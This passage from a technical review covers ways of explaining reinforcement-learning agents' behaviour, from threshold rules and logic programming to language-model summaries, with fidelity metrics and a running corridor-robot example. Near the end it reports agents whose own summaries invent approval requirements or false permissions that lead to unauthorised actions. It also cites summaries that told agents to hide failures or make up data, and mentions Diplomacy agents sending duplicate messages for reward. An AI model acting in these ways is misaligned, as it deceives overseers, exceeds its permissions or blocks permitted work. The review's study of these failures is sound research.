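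For nine search-and-rescue robots with seven tasks, a "when" answer contained nine certain conditions and two uncertain ones. Applying Hayes and Shah's method to each robot and merging the answers gave 54 conditions. In a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, however, all 153 conditions were uncertain, so the answer stated each one with "may" and was of little use. In a study with 21 people, participants answered significantly more questions correctly with the new explanations than with the merged answers, for all three question types. The merged answers were a weak baseline, though, because Hayes and Shah had not designed their method for teams.

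### When an action occurs under every condition

Quine–McCluskey does not allow for exceptions. If an agent has taken an action at least once in every combination of predicates, the shortest formula for that action is "always". Ahmad Terra and colleagues met this problem in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* when they applied Hayes and Shah's method to three standard simulations, with each feature divided into high and low. The method produced no explanation for CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) or Mountain Car. Mountain Car has only two features, position and speed, which give four combinations, so a few exceptions are enough for an action to appear in all of them.

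The algorithm also gets slower as predicates are added. Terra and colleagues give its time complexity as $3^n/n$ for $n$ predicates, which is about 5,900 for ten predicates and 174 million for twenty.

Their own method first trains a small decision tree for each feature to predict the agent's action from that feature alone. The values at which the tree splits become the boundaries between levels, so "low" ends where the agent's behaviour tends to change. The method then takes the states in which the agent chose a given action and groups similar ones into clusters. In each cluster, it keeps the most common combinations of levels until they make up a set share of the cluster, usually 70%. A feature enters the sentence only if it has the same level in every combination kept.

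A fixed template turns the result into words, and a language model only converts the user's question into a database query. The sentences are fairly long. One condition for tilting an antenna upwards involves interference, signal quality, signal strength, throughput and the current tilt, and it is the first of several alternatives joined by "or".

### Running the rules in place of the agent

To test such sentences, Terra and colleagues converted them into a program that can choose actions. A state may meet the conditions for several actions, so each condition has a weight, and the program picks the action whose conditions have the largest total weight. If a state meets none of the conditions, the program uses the nearest one.

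They tried four weights. The paper prints the same formula for the first two, $N_{ca}/N_a$, where $N_{ca}$ is the number of steps on which condition $c$ held and the agent took action $a$, and $N_a$ is the number of steps on which it took $a$. But the text describes the second weight as the percentage of times the agent took the action under the condition, so the formula should be

$$w_2 = \frac{N_{ca}}{N_c},$$

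where $N_c$ is the number of steps on which the condition held. The results point the same way. The first weight matched 60.3% of the agent's actions on average and the second 68.3%, whereas identical formulas would have given identical results.

The corridor robot shows how the two weights differ. In 100 runs, it is expected to spend 116 steps in cell 2, moving right on 80 of them and left on 36. Over all cells, it is expected to move right 244 times and left 52 times. For the condition "in cell 2", the first weight is 80/244 = 0.33 for right and 36/52 = 0.69 for left, so the program would go left. The first weight favours rare actions because it divides by the total number of times the robot takes each action. The second weight is 80/116 = 0.69 for right and 36/116 = 0.31 for left, so the program would go right, as the robot usually does in cell 2.

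With two levels per feature, the programs matched these shares of the trained agents' actions, averaged over several settings:

| Task | Hayes and Shah's method | Clustering method |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | no explanation | 73.2% |
| Mountain Car | no explanation | 75.1% |
| LunarLander | 42.8% | 41.4% |
| Antenna tilt | 72.0% | 72.6% |

The clustering method always produced an answer, but it was no more accurate than the other method where both worked. In LunarLander, which has four actions, an accuracy of about 41% is poor. In CartPole, guessing would be right half the time, and the rules reached only about 17% of the highest score. Terra and colleagues note that a few wrong actions in critical states can ruin a run.

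The rules for Mountain Car improved with good settings and more levels for each feature. With two levels, the rules matched 87.9% of actions overall, but only 62.7% when the three actions were weighted equally, so they may have almost never chosen one of the three. With five levels, both figures were 91.6%. Adjusting the thresholds to improve the match raised the overall figure to 93.7%. The rules could now drive the car to the top in some runs, and the average run lasted 63% of the time limit, down from 69% before the adjustment.

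In the antenna task, which is the industrial one, seven simulated base stations serve 10,000 users. At each step, an agent tilts its antenna up one degree, tilts it down one degree or leaves it in place. The reward depends on the coverage and quality of the signal.

| Controller | Levels | Actions matched | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained agent | – | – | 11.08 |
| Hayes and Shah's rules | 2 | 72.0% | 10.54 |
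| Clustering, adjusted to reduce overlap between actions | 2 | 70.4% | 10.88 |
| Clustering, no adjustment | 6 | 78.9% | 9.94 |
| Clustering, adjusted to improve the match | 6 | 80.2% | 10.10 |

The rules that matched the fewest actions kept 98% of the agent's reward, and those that matched the most kept 91%. Small differences here may be chance, because each simulation was expensive to run. But there is no reason to expect the two rankings to agree, as a standard identity makes clear. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, uses a discounted version of it to check rules against an agent. For a task that ends, we can write it as

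$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) = \sum_s \eta(s)\,\big[Q^{\hat\pi}(s,\pi(s)) - V^{\hat\pi}(s)\big],$$

where $J$ is the average return from the start of a run, $\hat\pi$ is the policy that follows the rules and $\eta(s)$ is the agent's expected number of visits to state $s$. The bracket is zero wherever the rules and the agent choose the same action. Elsewhere, it is the value of taking the agent's action once and then going back to the rules.

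Suppose the rule "always go right" replaces the corridor policy. The rule would deliver more loads, but it describes the policy badly because the two disagree in both low-battery states. In cell 3, a single left move loses no delivery, because the rule would then bring the robot back and deliver the load. In cell 2, a left move ends the run and loses the delivery. The sum is 0.16 × 0 + 0.36 × (−1) = −0.36, which is the difference between the robot's 0.64 deliveries per run and the rule's 1, and all of it comes from cell 2.

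Counting disagreements without measuring how much each one reduces the total reward gives a very weak guarantee. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the usual worst-case bound for rules that differ from the agent on 1% of (discounted) steps is a loss of 200, which is the largest possible difference between any two policies. Garrido-Merchán's bound, which accounts for the reduction from each disagreement, was typically about 13,700 times tighter in a task with 16,944 states where an agent fetches a key and opens a door. It requires a complete model of the environment, which few practical tasks have.

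Garrido-Merchán also let a program edit the rules and keep any change that raised the return. The edited rules reached the best possible return in every run and outperformed all 15 agents whose training had stopped early. This helps anyone who wants a readable controller, but the edited rules no longer explain the original agent.

### How many levels, and how long a rule

More levels usually make rules more accurate but longer. Across Terra and colleagues' four tasks, the average match rose from 74.7% with two levels to 80.2% with five, then levelled off. The average number of conditions in an explanation rose from about 15 to 20.

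Thresholds work badly when an action depends on a combination of features. Suppose a robot turns back when its battery percentage is less than ten times its distance from home in metres. On a plot of battery against distance, the boundary is a sloping line, which threshold rules can only approximate with steps. Garrido-Merchán proved that with $B$ levels for each of $d$ features, the share of mismatched actions shrinks in proportion to $1/B$, but the number of rules needed for a sloping boundary can grow as $B^{d-1}$. With four features, halving the error would take about eight times as many rules. In CartPole, which has four features, rules of this kind earned less reward than decision trees in all 15 repetitions.

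*ORCAID* (2026) avoids the steps by testing weighted sums of features, so one test can follow a sloping boundary. It handles agents with continuous actions and achieves high fidelity with few parameters, but it assumes that the agent always takes the same action in the same state. Such a test is easy to put into words only if the sum has a natural meaning, as in the example above, where the test means "there is not enough charge to get home". Most weighted sums have no such meaning. The researchers used a language model to judge how readable their rules were and have not yet checked whether people agree.

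Leaving out exceptions can also shorten a rule. Terra and colleagues got a match of 67.4% when they kept the most common 70% of combinations in a cluster, and 63.1% when they kept them all. But the exceptions may be the states that matter. In 100 corridor runs, the robot moves left 52 times, 36 of them in cell 2 and 16 in cell 3. If these moves form one cluster, the 70% setting, which rounds down to 36 steps, keeps cell 2 and drops cell 3. The sentence becomes "I go left when the battery is low and I am in cell 2". It now omits the state in cell 3 where the robot turns back one step from its goal, and includes a position that makes no difference. The discarded cases are worth reading before the sentence is published.

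### When one condition leads to two actions

Hayes and Shah's method simplifies the conditions for each action separately, so the same condition can appear in the answers for two actions. For the corridor robot, "in cell 2" appears in the answers for both left and right. Terra and colleagues use weights to choose the more common action, which works for a program that has to pick one but hides the other action from a reader.

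Garrido-Merchán puts the rules in order and uses the first one that applies, with a default at the end. For the corridor, this gives "If the battery is low, go left. Otherwise, go right." Ordered rules never conflict, but they can't be read in isolation. The second rule, "go right", is false without "otherwise". To understand the last rule in a list of 20, a reader has to keep in mind that the first 19 didn't apply.

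Changing the predicates is often the better remedy. Terra and colleagues take the states that meet a shared condition, train a small decision tree to separate the actions within them, and use its splits to move the thresholds. In Mountain Car, this cut the average number of shared conditions from 1.9 to 0.9 and raised the match from 91.6% to 92.8%. If no threshold separates the actions, the logged action probabilities can show, as with the plots, whether a predicate is missing. Until the predicates separate the actions, an accurate sentence includes the frequencies: "In cell 2, the robot goes right on 69% of visits and left on 31%."

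### Who names the predicates

A threshold that fits the data can differ from what an expert means by a word such as "high". In an example from Terra and colleagues, a radio engineer calls signal quality high above 13 decibels, but the agent's actions separate more cleanly at 10. A sentence that uses 10 is more accurate, but the engineer will misunderstand it unless it includes the number, which is easy to print next to the word. On average, thresholds from decision trees gave a better match than medians in all four tasks, most clearly in LunarLander (49.0% against 33.8%).

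Many tasks need predicates about other objects, such as "a car is crossing ahead". Inductive logic programming uses examples of such predicates to learn rules with variables that can stand for any car or any distance. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) wrote the predicates by hand and listed which were true in each recorded state. The program ILASP then searched for the shortest set of rules that implied the action the agent took and no other action. One rule from a simulated warehouse means "move forward if you are carrying nothing and a shelf due for delivery is at most one cell to the north".

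The "activation rate" measures how often the rules agree with the agent. It is the share of steps with a given action on which the rules imply that action. For two warehouse robots that learned to work together, the rate for all the rules rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end, so the rules, though they look sensible, account for less than a third of what the trained robots did. The activation rate also can't detect rules that are too broad, because for the corridor robot, the pair "always go left" and "always go right" would score 100% on both actions.

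The rules for loading a shelf were the most successful and improved the most during training, while those for moving and turning hardly improved. Veronese and colleagues' explanation is that movements can replace one another (three left turns equal one right turn), but nothing can replace loading. The choice of predicates may be another reason. They cover what the robot is carrying and the positions of nearby shelves, robots and delivery points, but not the direction the robot is facing. If "north" means north on the map, no rule made from these predicates can determine whether the robot should turn or go straight ahead. In a driving task where a car crosses a junction, the rules captured speeding up and slowing down better than keeping a steady speed, which the car did in many different circumstances.

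To find out which predicates mattered, the researchers randomly changed the values in one predicate at a time and measured the activation rate again. In the warehouse, the rate fell most when they changed the predicates for what the robot was carrying and where the shelves were. The other robot's position mattered least, so they suggest that an analyst could probably leave it out.

Translating rules into words by hand can also introduce mistakes. One loading rule requires a shelf at distance zero to the east and to the south, which seems to mean that the robot is in the shelf's cell. In the paper's explanation of that rule, however, the robot is one cell below the shelf. A fixed template would at least have kept the distance of zero.

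When Veronese and colleagues tested the rules from the small warehouse on recordings from a larger one, the activation rates fell, although the rate for loading stayed fairly high. Garrido-Merchán had more success with nine rules learned on an 8 by 8 grid, where an agent must collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The same rules scored 0.947 on a 6 by 6 grid and 0.988 on a 16 by 16 grid, while decision trees that used the agent's coordinates scored zero on both.

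The rules succeed mostly because of one predicate, which gives the next move on the shortest route to an object. A search program works out that route, avoiding walls and the locked door. "Take the shortest route to the key" is a good short description of the agent's behaviour, and it holds on a grid of any size because the search program finds the route. But we can't tell from this description whether the network itself could find its way on a grid of another size.

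## Writing a description with a language model

The sentences in the previous section combine predicates that somebody has chosen and named, so they can't express a pattern nobody thought of. A language model isn't limited to those predicates. It can turn a log into ordinary prose and describe habits that only show over many steps, such as following a wall or always opening the red door first. But it can also add things that are not in the log. If we gave it the corridor robot's runs and asked why the robot turns back when its battery is low, it might well answer that the robot is going home to recharge. That is a reasonable guess about delivery robots, but this corridor has no charger, and the robot gets no reward for saving its battery.

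### Training a network on players' commentary

Before large language models were widely available, researchers trained small networks on what people said while playing a game. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played Frogger, and matched their remarks to 225 moves. The researchers then wrote a grammar that imitated these remarks and used it to produce a sentence for every situation, so that they could mark generated sentences right or wrong. They trained a network, of the kind normally used for translation, to produce a sentence from the situation before a move, the move itself and the situation afterwards. On three maps, it produced the right type of sentence for 69% to 80% of new examples, compared with 17% to 20% for always using the most common type.

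"Right" here means close to what a human player would have said. The network's input contains nothing about how the agent chose its move, so two agents that made the same move for different reasons would get the same sentence. Ehsan and colleagues accepted this limitation. People often can't tell how they reached a decision and make up a reason when pressed, but their listeners still learn something from the answer. The researchers expected human-sounding reasons to be easier for non-experts to follow than Q-values, to come fast enough for people working alongside a machine, and to build trust. Anyone who needed a more accurate account would have to use another method as well.

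In their study, 53 people watched three robots that behaved identically. People were most satisfied with the robot that gave reasons, less satisfied with the one that announced its moves, and least satisfied with the one that displayed numbers. One participant wrote that the robot that gave reasons "felt like a friend rather than a robot". Because the robots behaved the same way, the ranking shows only which style of communication people preferred.

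Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, replaced the grammar with real speech. Their version of Frogger paused for ten seconds after each move so that the player could explain it, and players could correct the automatic transcript. Sixty players supplied more than 2,000 examples. They trained two versions of the network. The focused version received only the 7-by-7 window of squares around the frog, which was all a reinforcement learning agent needed to play well, and the complete version received the whole board. For a backward jump, the focused version produced "I had to move back so that I do not fall off", while the complete version produced a longer explanation about a log that would not arrive in time.

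When 65 people compared the two, 48 had more confidence in an agent that gave the complete version's reasons, and 15 in the other. But the complete version, unlike the focused one, could cite a log at the far edge of the board as the reason for a move. That reason would be false for an agent that sees only the window, because it can't react to the log. The moves in this study, and in a related one with 128 people, came from human players, so neither study tested whether the sentences matched an agent's behaviour.

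### SySLLM: fifty episodes in one prompt

*From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2025) presents SySLLM, a method for describing a whole policy instead of a single move. SySLLM first turns the log into text, using one function to caption each observation and another to caption each action. For the corridor robot, a step might become "The robot is in cell 3 and its battery is low. It moves left." The log also includes the reward collected so far, so the summary can cover how well the agent does.

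Admoni and colleagues logged 50 episodes and put all the captions into one prompt for a large language model. The prompt also described the task, explained how to read the captions (for example, that they are from the agent's point of view) and specified what the summary should contain. The model had no special training for this. Its answers vary between attempts, so the researchers generated ten summaries and kept a middling one.

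Fifty corridor runs would contain about 148 steps, eight of them in cell 3 with a low battery. That is enough to describe the robot correctly, though fifty episodes are too few to catch rare behaviour reliably. The captions are a bigger risk, because if they left out the battery, the log would show the robot moving both left and right from cell 3 with nothing to explain the difference. The language model would then have to describe the robot as indecisive or make up a reason.

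The first version of the paper covers seven agents in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid puzzles with keys, doors and obstacles. According to the summaries, one agent headed for the nearest key and then for the door, while a short-sighted agent followed the right-hand wall and reacted only to nearby objects. A third agent, which acted at random, was described as picking up keys and dropping them without using them. In another puzzle, the summary correctly described the agent as opening the red door before the blue one. Predicates on a single state are badly suited to describing this kind of order.

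In MiniGrid, hand-written rules produced the captions from the simulator's data. With a real robot there may be only video, so Admoni and colleagues suggest writing the captions with object detectors or vision-language models, which take images as well as text. This would add another source of error. If the captioning model mistook a full battery light for an empty one, the summary would repeat the mistake.

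### Comparing the summaries with six experts

To check the summaries, Admoni and colleagues recruited six graduate students who train reinforcement learning agents. For each agent, three of the students watched about two minutes of video and each wrote a summary, following instructions similar to the language model's.

Recall is the share of an expert's points that also appear in the SySLLM summary, with half a point for a partial match. If an expert made five points and the summary included three fully and one partly, recall would be 3.5/5 = 0.7. Precision is the share of the summary's points that the expert accepts. To measure it, the researchers showed each expert the summary's points that the expert had not made and asked whether they were correct.

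| Agent's task | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door (goal-directed agent) | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Unlock a door (short-sighted agent) | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Avoid moving obstacles | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Cross a gap in lava | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Open a red door, then a blue one | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Find a way past walls | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The scores behind these averages differ widely between experts. For the goal-directed agent, the same summary had a recall of 0.50 against one expert's points and 0.92 against another's. With only three experts per agent, replacing one could noticeably change the score.

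All three experts rejected one claim about the agent that had to get past walls: "The agent frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles." Checking is not one of the agent's actions. The captions mention nearby walls at many steps, and the language model may have turned these mentions into an action. An analyst can catch this kind of error by trying to match each verb in a summary to a recorded action.

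Precision measures whether experts agree with a claim, which can differ from whether it is true. The summary was based on 50 episodes, but the experts saw only two minutes of video. An expert whose video didn't show the corridor robot turning back in cell 3 might reject a correct claim that it does. Experts might also accept a false claim because it sounds sensible and nothing in the video contradicts it. If an expert assumes that an agent is pursuing the obvious goal, and the language model's summary is based on the same assumption, the expert will agree with the summary even when the assumption is wrong. Some of the claims didn't need an expert. One summary put the length of an episode at 15 to 25 steps, which anyone can check against the log. It would be safer to calculate such figures first and give them to the model.

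The later version of the paper adds two agents that play Crafter, an open-world survival game, and reports slightly higher averages of 0.84 for both recall and precision. It also discusses the method's limits more fully. Prompt length is limited, so a summary may miss rare behaviour or patterns that take a long time to appear. Admoni and colleagues also expect language models to invent explanations mostly when an agent's behaviour is unusual or complex, which is also when people most need an explanation. Lay participants liked the summaries better than HIGHLIGHTS clips but, as with the talking robots, their preference doesn't show that the summaries are accurate.

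### Explaining one action from a decision tree

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, try to prevent such inventions by giving the language model much less to read. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a decision tree to copy the policy.
2. For the state in question, follow the tree from top to bottom and write down the tests along the way.
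3. Give the language model this path, the agent's action, a description of the task and a few examples, and ask it to explain the action.

The tree for the corridor robot has a single test, so the path for cell 3 with a low battery would be "the battery is not high, so move left". The path does not include the cell number, so the language model is unlikely to give the distance from home as the reason for the move. The model could still add that the robot wants to recharge.

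DAgger trains the tree by letting it act, looking up what the policy would have done in the states the tree reached, and retraining the tree with these extra examples. Without these examples, a small mistake could lead the tree into states it had never learned to handle. The paper presents the approach as working from observed states and actions alone, but DAgger also needs a policy that we can run in new states.

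The main test was a search-and-rescue game in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats the victims underneath. Zhang and colleagues wrote the agents by hand, so they knew each agent's true strategy. A rescue-first engineer clears rubble as soon as it finds any, while a search-first engineer explores every room before clearing anything. The researchers called a state ambiguous if both engineers would take the same action now but different actions next.

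GPT-4 wrote explanations from the decision path, from a sample of raw state-action pairs, or with no information about the agent's past behaviour. An expert marked 20 explanations for each figure below. For the last two rows, GPT-4 used its explanation to predict the agent's next action in states where the current action would complete a goal, such as clearing a piece of rubble.

| What GPT-4 got right | Agent | From the path | From raw pairs | From neither |
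|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy, in ambiguous states | Search-first | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Strategy, in ambiguous states | Rescue-first | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Particular goal, in ambiguous states | Search-first | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Particular goal, in ambiguous states | Rescue-first | 85% | 75% | 75% |
| Next action, after a short-term goal | Search-first | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| Next action, after a short-term goal | Rescue-first | 40% | 75% | 65% |

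GPT-4 never identified the search-first agent's strategy from the raw pairs, even though they came from the agent's own behaviour. It assumed the agent was rescue-first, because that is what one would expect in a rescue game. The path corrected this assumption because it consisted mostly of tests for unexplored rooms. Results were similar for an agent that ignored victims and rubble and followed a fixed route. GPT-4 recognised this strategy 80% of the time from the path and almost never without it.

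The same default makes the rescue-first results look better than they are. With no record of the agent's behaviour, GPT-4 still named the right strategy 70% of the time. Tests of a description method should therefore use agents that do something unexpected, since a language model can describe a conventional agent correctly without using the evidence. The corridor robot is a good test case because it turns back when it is one step from its goal.

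Another weakness of the path is that it contains only the tests that lead to the current action. If the rescue-first engineer is about to clear some rubble, the path may consist of little more than a test for rubble, which doesn't help predict where the engineer will go afterwards. GPT-4 predicted the next action correctly in only 8 of 20 such cases, compared with 15 of 20 from raw pairs. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding the current observation to the prompt. Even for the search-first agent, the explanations usually identified the strategy correctly but not the particular goal, such as which room the engineer was heading for.

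Explanations generated from the path contained far fewer invented facts than the others. GPT-4 sometimes invented more facts when given raw pairs than when given no record, because it answered more cautiously without a record. A long log therefore doesn't prevent invented facts if the language model can't find the pattern in it.

These agents followed fairly simple hand-written rules, which a tree can copy well. A neural network may be harder to copy, and wherever the tree gets the action wrong, the language model's description would be based on a false account of the decision. The analyst should first check that the tree gives the same action as the policy in the state being explained. Like the rules in the previous section, the tree also needs named features and can't work directly from images.

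### Do better language models solve the problem?

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and some of its mistakes came from weak reasoning. Newer models reason better. *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) compared seven language models on the same task. For each action, the models received the state and a score for how strongly each feature had influenced the agent's network. Calculating these scores requires access to the network, so the descriptions draw on more than the agent's observed behaviour.

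The researchers scored the soundness of explanations of 15 states in CartPole and 15 in LunarLander from 0 to 2. An explanation scored 0 if it contradicted the agent's goal or contained a factual error, such as saying that the left engine corrects a tilt to the right.

| Language model | CartPole | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2.00 | 1.93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.81 | 1.51 |
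| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.75 | 1.39 |
| GPT-4o | 1.78 | 1.05 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.42 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.09 | 0.48 |

The top two are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Revision or training could improve the others. When GPT-4o criticised and rewrote its explanations over four rounds, its LunarLander score rose to 1.84. The smallest model reached only 1.00 this way, probably because it was also a poor critic, but it scored 2.00 when DeepSeek R1 criticised and marked its explanations. Training the smallest model on 500 explanations from o1-preview raised its score to 1.90 without any rewriting. Current models are much stronger than any of these, so mistakes about simple physics should no longer be the main concern.

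The marking scheme also has a more basic problem, which a better model would not fix. An explanation gets full marks for soundness only if it connects the action to the agent's goal, which works when the action is sensible. But the corridor robot in cell 3 turns left because its battery is low, and so loses a delivery it could have made. An accurate explanation would say this, but it couldn't get full marks because the action doesn't serve the goal. Saying that the robot was going to recharge would look better to a marker who didn't know there was no charger. Under a scheme like this, a language model scores higher by finding a good reason for every action, even a faulty one.

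Belouadah and colleagues also had three language models mark the LunarLander explanations. The models gave the same soundness mark as the human markers 76% of the time. That may be enough agreement to rank methods, but the models use the same marking scheme as the humans, so they share its bias towards reasons that sound sensible.

### When the record is too long for one prompt

For Crafter, Admoni and colleagues summarised each of five episodes separately and then merged the summaries. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) needed more stages in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, where they studied how agents' behaviour changed during training. The agents were language models trained by reinforcement learning to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers negotiate, form alliances and betray one another.

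The record of one game is about 50,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). One language model shortened each record to about 10,000 tokens, with instructions to keep negotiations, strategic decisions and anything odd. It then combined the summaries from each batch of 36 games, all from the same stage of training, into a single summary of about 10,000 tokens. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, read 50 of these batch summaries and proposed 14 hypotheses about what had changed.

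Summarising by batch kept early and late games separate, which is necessary for answering a question about change. To compare two agents, we would group the games by agent instead. Summarising loses a lot of detail, because each batch summary is 180 times shorter than the 1.8 million tokens of game records it replaces. Something that happened in only one of the 36 games is lost if the model omits it in either of two rounds of shortening, both done before the model is given the question.

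Three developers of the training environment rated these hypotheses together with others from a different method, without knowing which method had produced each one. The summary-based hypotheses scored highest. The developers considered them worth exploring in 90% of judgements and easy to apply to new examples in 86%.

Yan and colleagues then tested whether the hypotheses were useful. A language model saw two 250-token excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and had to put them in order, with and without a hypothesis. They report that only 3 of the 14 hypotheses significantly improved its accuracy. Even that may be too many, because the three examples they list have p-values between 0.65 and 0.75, far from significant. When 32 volunteers did a similar test, only one of six summary-based hypotheses improved their accuracy. That hypothesis, that the agent increasingly turned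 against Germany, raised accuracy by 41 percentage points.

This was a hard test for hypotheses about strategy. An excerpt of 250 tokens is 0.5% of a game and may show no trace of a plan that takes the whole game to unfold, so the other hypotheses may still be true. Counting attacks on Germany in every game, batch by batch, would be a fairer test of the hypothesis about those attacks. Still, the experts' high ratings were clearly a poor guide to which hypotheses would help anyone tell early games from late ones.

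In the competing method, the researchers fed the game records to a separate language model and used a sparse autoencoder to split that model's internal activity into many features, which each tend to respond to one kind of text. A language model then described the features and grouped similar ones. Of the 29 groups, 26 passed the automatic test. The researchers tried 12 groups on volunteers, and 7 helped. This method revealed that the agent had begun to play the part of Napoleon, which was mostly absent from the summaries. It also showed that the agent sent duplicate messages, which earned a small reward, and wrote duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. The summaries were better at revealing alliances and mistakes in using the game's tools, so the two methods work best together.

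Yan and colleagues also put ten of the feature-based hypotheses into the instructions of an untrained agent to test whether the behaviours described would help it. The agent's average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. The paper reports p = 0.006, but its averages and spreads give a p-value slightly above 0.05 with the ten games played in each condition. The reported value would fit 20 games in each condition. The result is encouraging but needs repeating with more games.

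When a log consists of numbers instead of conversations, we can shorten it more simply by counting the visits and actions in each state, or group of states, and giving the language model the resulting table. The corridor robot needs only five rows, whether the log holds 50 runs or 50,000, and the rare states stay visible. The table omits the order of events, so it helps to add a few complete runs.

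### Agents that describe themselves

An agent can also be built to describe its own behaviour. In *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution*, Wulff, Maharjan and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to control a robot arm that pushes objects around a table. Given a camera image and an instruction, the model produces both a sentence about its next step and a code for the movement. It learned by imitating recorded, captioned demonstrations rather than from rewards.

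The researchers found that producing a sentence often improved the predicted movements. They measured this by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the predicted movement points in the same direction as the demonstrator's and 0 when the two are at right angles. In the best case, producing a sentence raised the average from 0.01 to 0.16, which is still very low, so even then the robot had hardly learned to move in the right direction. With some other settings, the sentence made no difference.

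The sentences looked better than the movements. Many were sensible descriptions of a next step, even when they used different words from the reference caption. This could mislead a person who reads a fluent sentence and assumes that the arm will do what it describes. The study compared the sentences with reference captions and the movements with demonstrations, but not the sentences with the movements they accompanied. Wulff and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a match. Counting how often the corridor robot announces "left" and then moves left would be a simple way to make this comparison.

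Language-model agents that work for a long time already write descriptions of their own behaviour. When the record of their work gets too long, they summarise it, discard most of the original and carry on from the summary. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, tested how accurately these summaries describe what the agent is allowed to do. The tasks were office and programming jobs, such as merging customer records or publishing a report. Unlike most tests of descriptions, the study had a record of the truth that didn't depend on anyone's opinion, because a separate list recorded which actions were allowed.

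Two small open-weight models wrote about 2,100 summaries in the main count. Unsupported restrictions, such as an approval requirement that did not exist, appeared in 1.2% of one model's summaries and 2.4% of the other's. False permissions appeared in 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively. In one case, the summary mentioned a manager's approval of a change but not its later withdrawal. The true rates are probably higher, because the two copies of Claude Opus 5.5 that made the final judgements read only the summaries that a simple program had flagged. Human readers who checked a sample also found more errors than the two copies did.

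A mistake in an agent's own summary can change what the agent does next, unlike a mistake in an observer's description. To measure this, Chu returned the task to the moment of the summary, replaced the false sentences with neutral filler and let the agent continue. Removing false permissions reduced the number of runs with unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 out of 120. The drop was smaller in a later set of runs, from 17 to 11 out of 48. Removing false restrictions made little difference in the main test, where the agent stopped to ask for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summaries and 119 with the edited ones.

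Larger models make such errors too. Chu cites an OpenAI report on summaries that its models wrote during training. Some contained instructions for the agent to hide failures or to make up missing data without disclosing it. OpenAI's checks flagged 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's.

Many of the invented restrictions seem to have started with one vague line in the agent's instructions, "Some actions need approval." The agents had to work out which actions these were, and often chose ordinary ones that didn't need it. When Chu replaced the line with one that specified where such requirements come from, the share of summaries with an unsupported restriction fell from 5.0% to 1.8% on the tasks used to develop the study, and from 1.8% to 0.3% on new ones. The agents still asked for approval about as often as before when they needed it.

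## Checking a description against the policy

A fluent description of an agent can contain an invented motive or leave out a rare but important action. Four checks help find such mistakes, and each can catch errors that the previous ones miss. An analyst can compare the description's figures with the log, use the description to predict the agent's actions in new runs, run the description as a policy, and edit a state to see whether the action changes as the description implies. The first two checks need only recordings, the third needs a simulator, and the fourth needs a policy that we can run on states we choose.

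### Comparing stated figures with the log

The numbers in a description are the easiest part to check. The summary of the door-unlocking agent put its episodes at 15 to 25 steps and its reward close to the maximum. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) measured both over 500 episodes in *SySLLM*, the first version of *From Actions to Words*. The average length was 20.25 steps, which fits the summary, but the average reward was 0.73 out of a possible 1, which is hard to call close to the maximum.

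The agent also failed in 7% of episodes, which the paper leaves out of its list of the summary's main points. An agent that acted at random never opened the door and always ran for 70 steps, so 70 is presumably the time limit. If the failed episodes ran to that limit, the successful ones averaged about 16.5 steps. The correct average of 20.25 steps therefore combines quick successes with long failures.

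Words such as "usually", "rarely" and "never" are also claims about frequency. "The robot rarely turns back" would be wrong for the corridor robot, which turns back in 36% of its runs.

### Predicting actions in held-out runs

A description should also fit runs that nobody used to write it. We set some runs aside beforehand and, at each step, compare the action the description implies with the one the agent took. We set aside whole runs because a random sample of steps would include near-copies of steps the writer had already seen.

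Fidelity, the share of steps where the description matches the policy's action, can be very misleading by itself. The corridor robot averages 2.96 moves per run, of which 2.44 are to the right. The description "The robot always goes right" therefore matches 82.4% of its steps but misses every return.

Calculating recall for each action exposes the fault. Recall here is the share of an action's steps that the description gets right. The description "always goes right" has a recall of 100% for right moves and 0% for left moves, so its average is 50%. With two actions, any description that always implies the same one averages 50%, however common that action is.

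| Description | Steps matched | Recall, right | Recall, left | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes right | 82.4% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Turns back only in cell 2 with a low battery | 94.6% | 100% | 69% | 85% |
| Turns back whenever the battery is low | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Average recall can also miss errors. The second description does well on both measures, but it is wrong in cell 3 when the battery is low. We would find this error by listing the mismatches state by state.

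### Coverage and vague descriptions

So far we have assumed that a description implies an action in every state. "The robot sometimes turns back when conditions are unfavourable" implies no particular action in any state, so no recording could contradict it. If we score a description only where it implies an action, vagueness doesn't lower its score. We therefore also need to report coverage, which here is the share of the robot's steps where the description implies an action.

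| Description | Coverage | Fidelity where it applies | Correct, out of all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes right | 100% | 82.4% | 82.4% |
| Goes right when the battery is high | 82.4% | 100% | 82.4% |
| Goes left when the battery is low | 17.6% | 100% | 17.6% |
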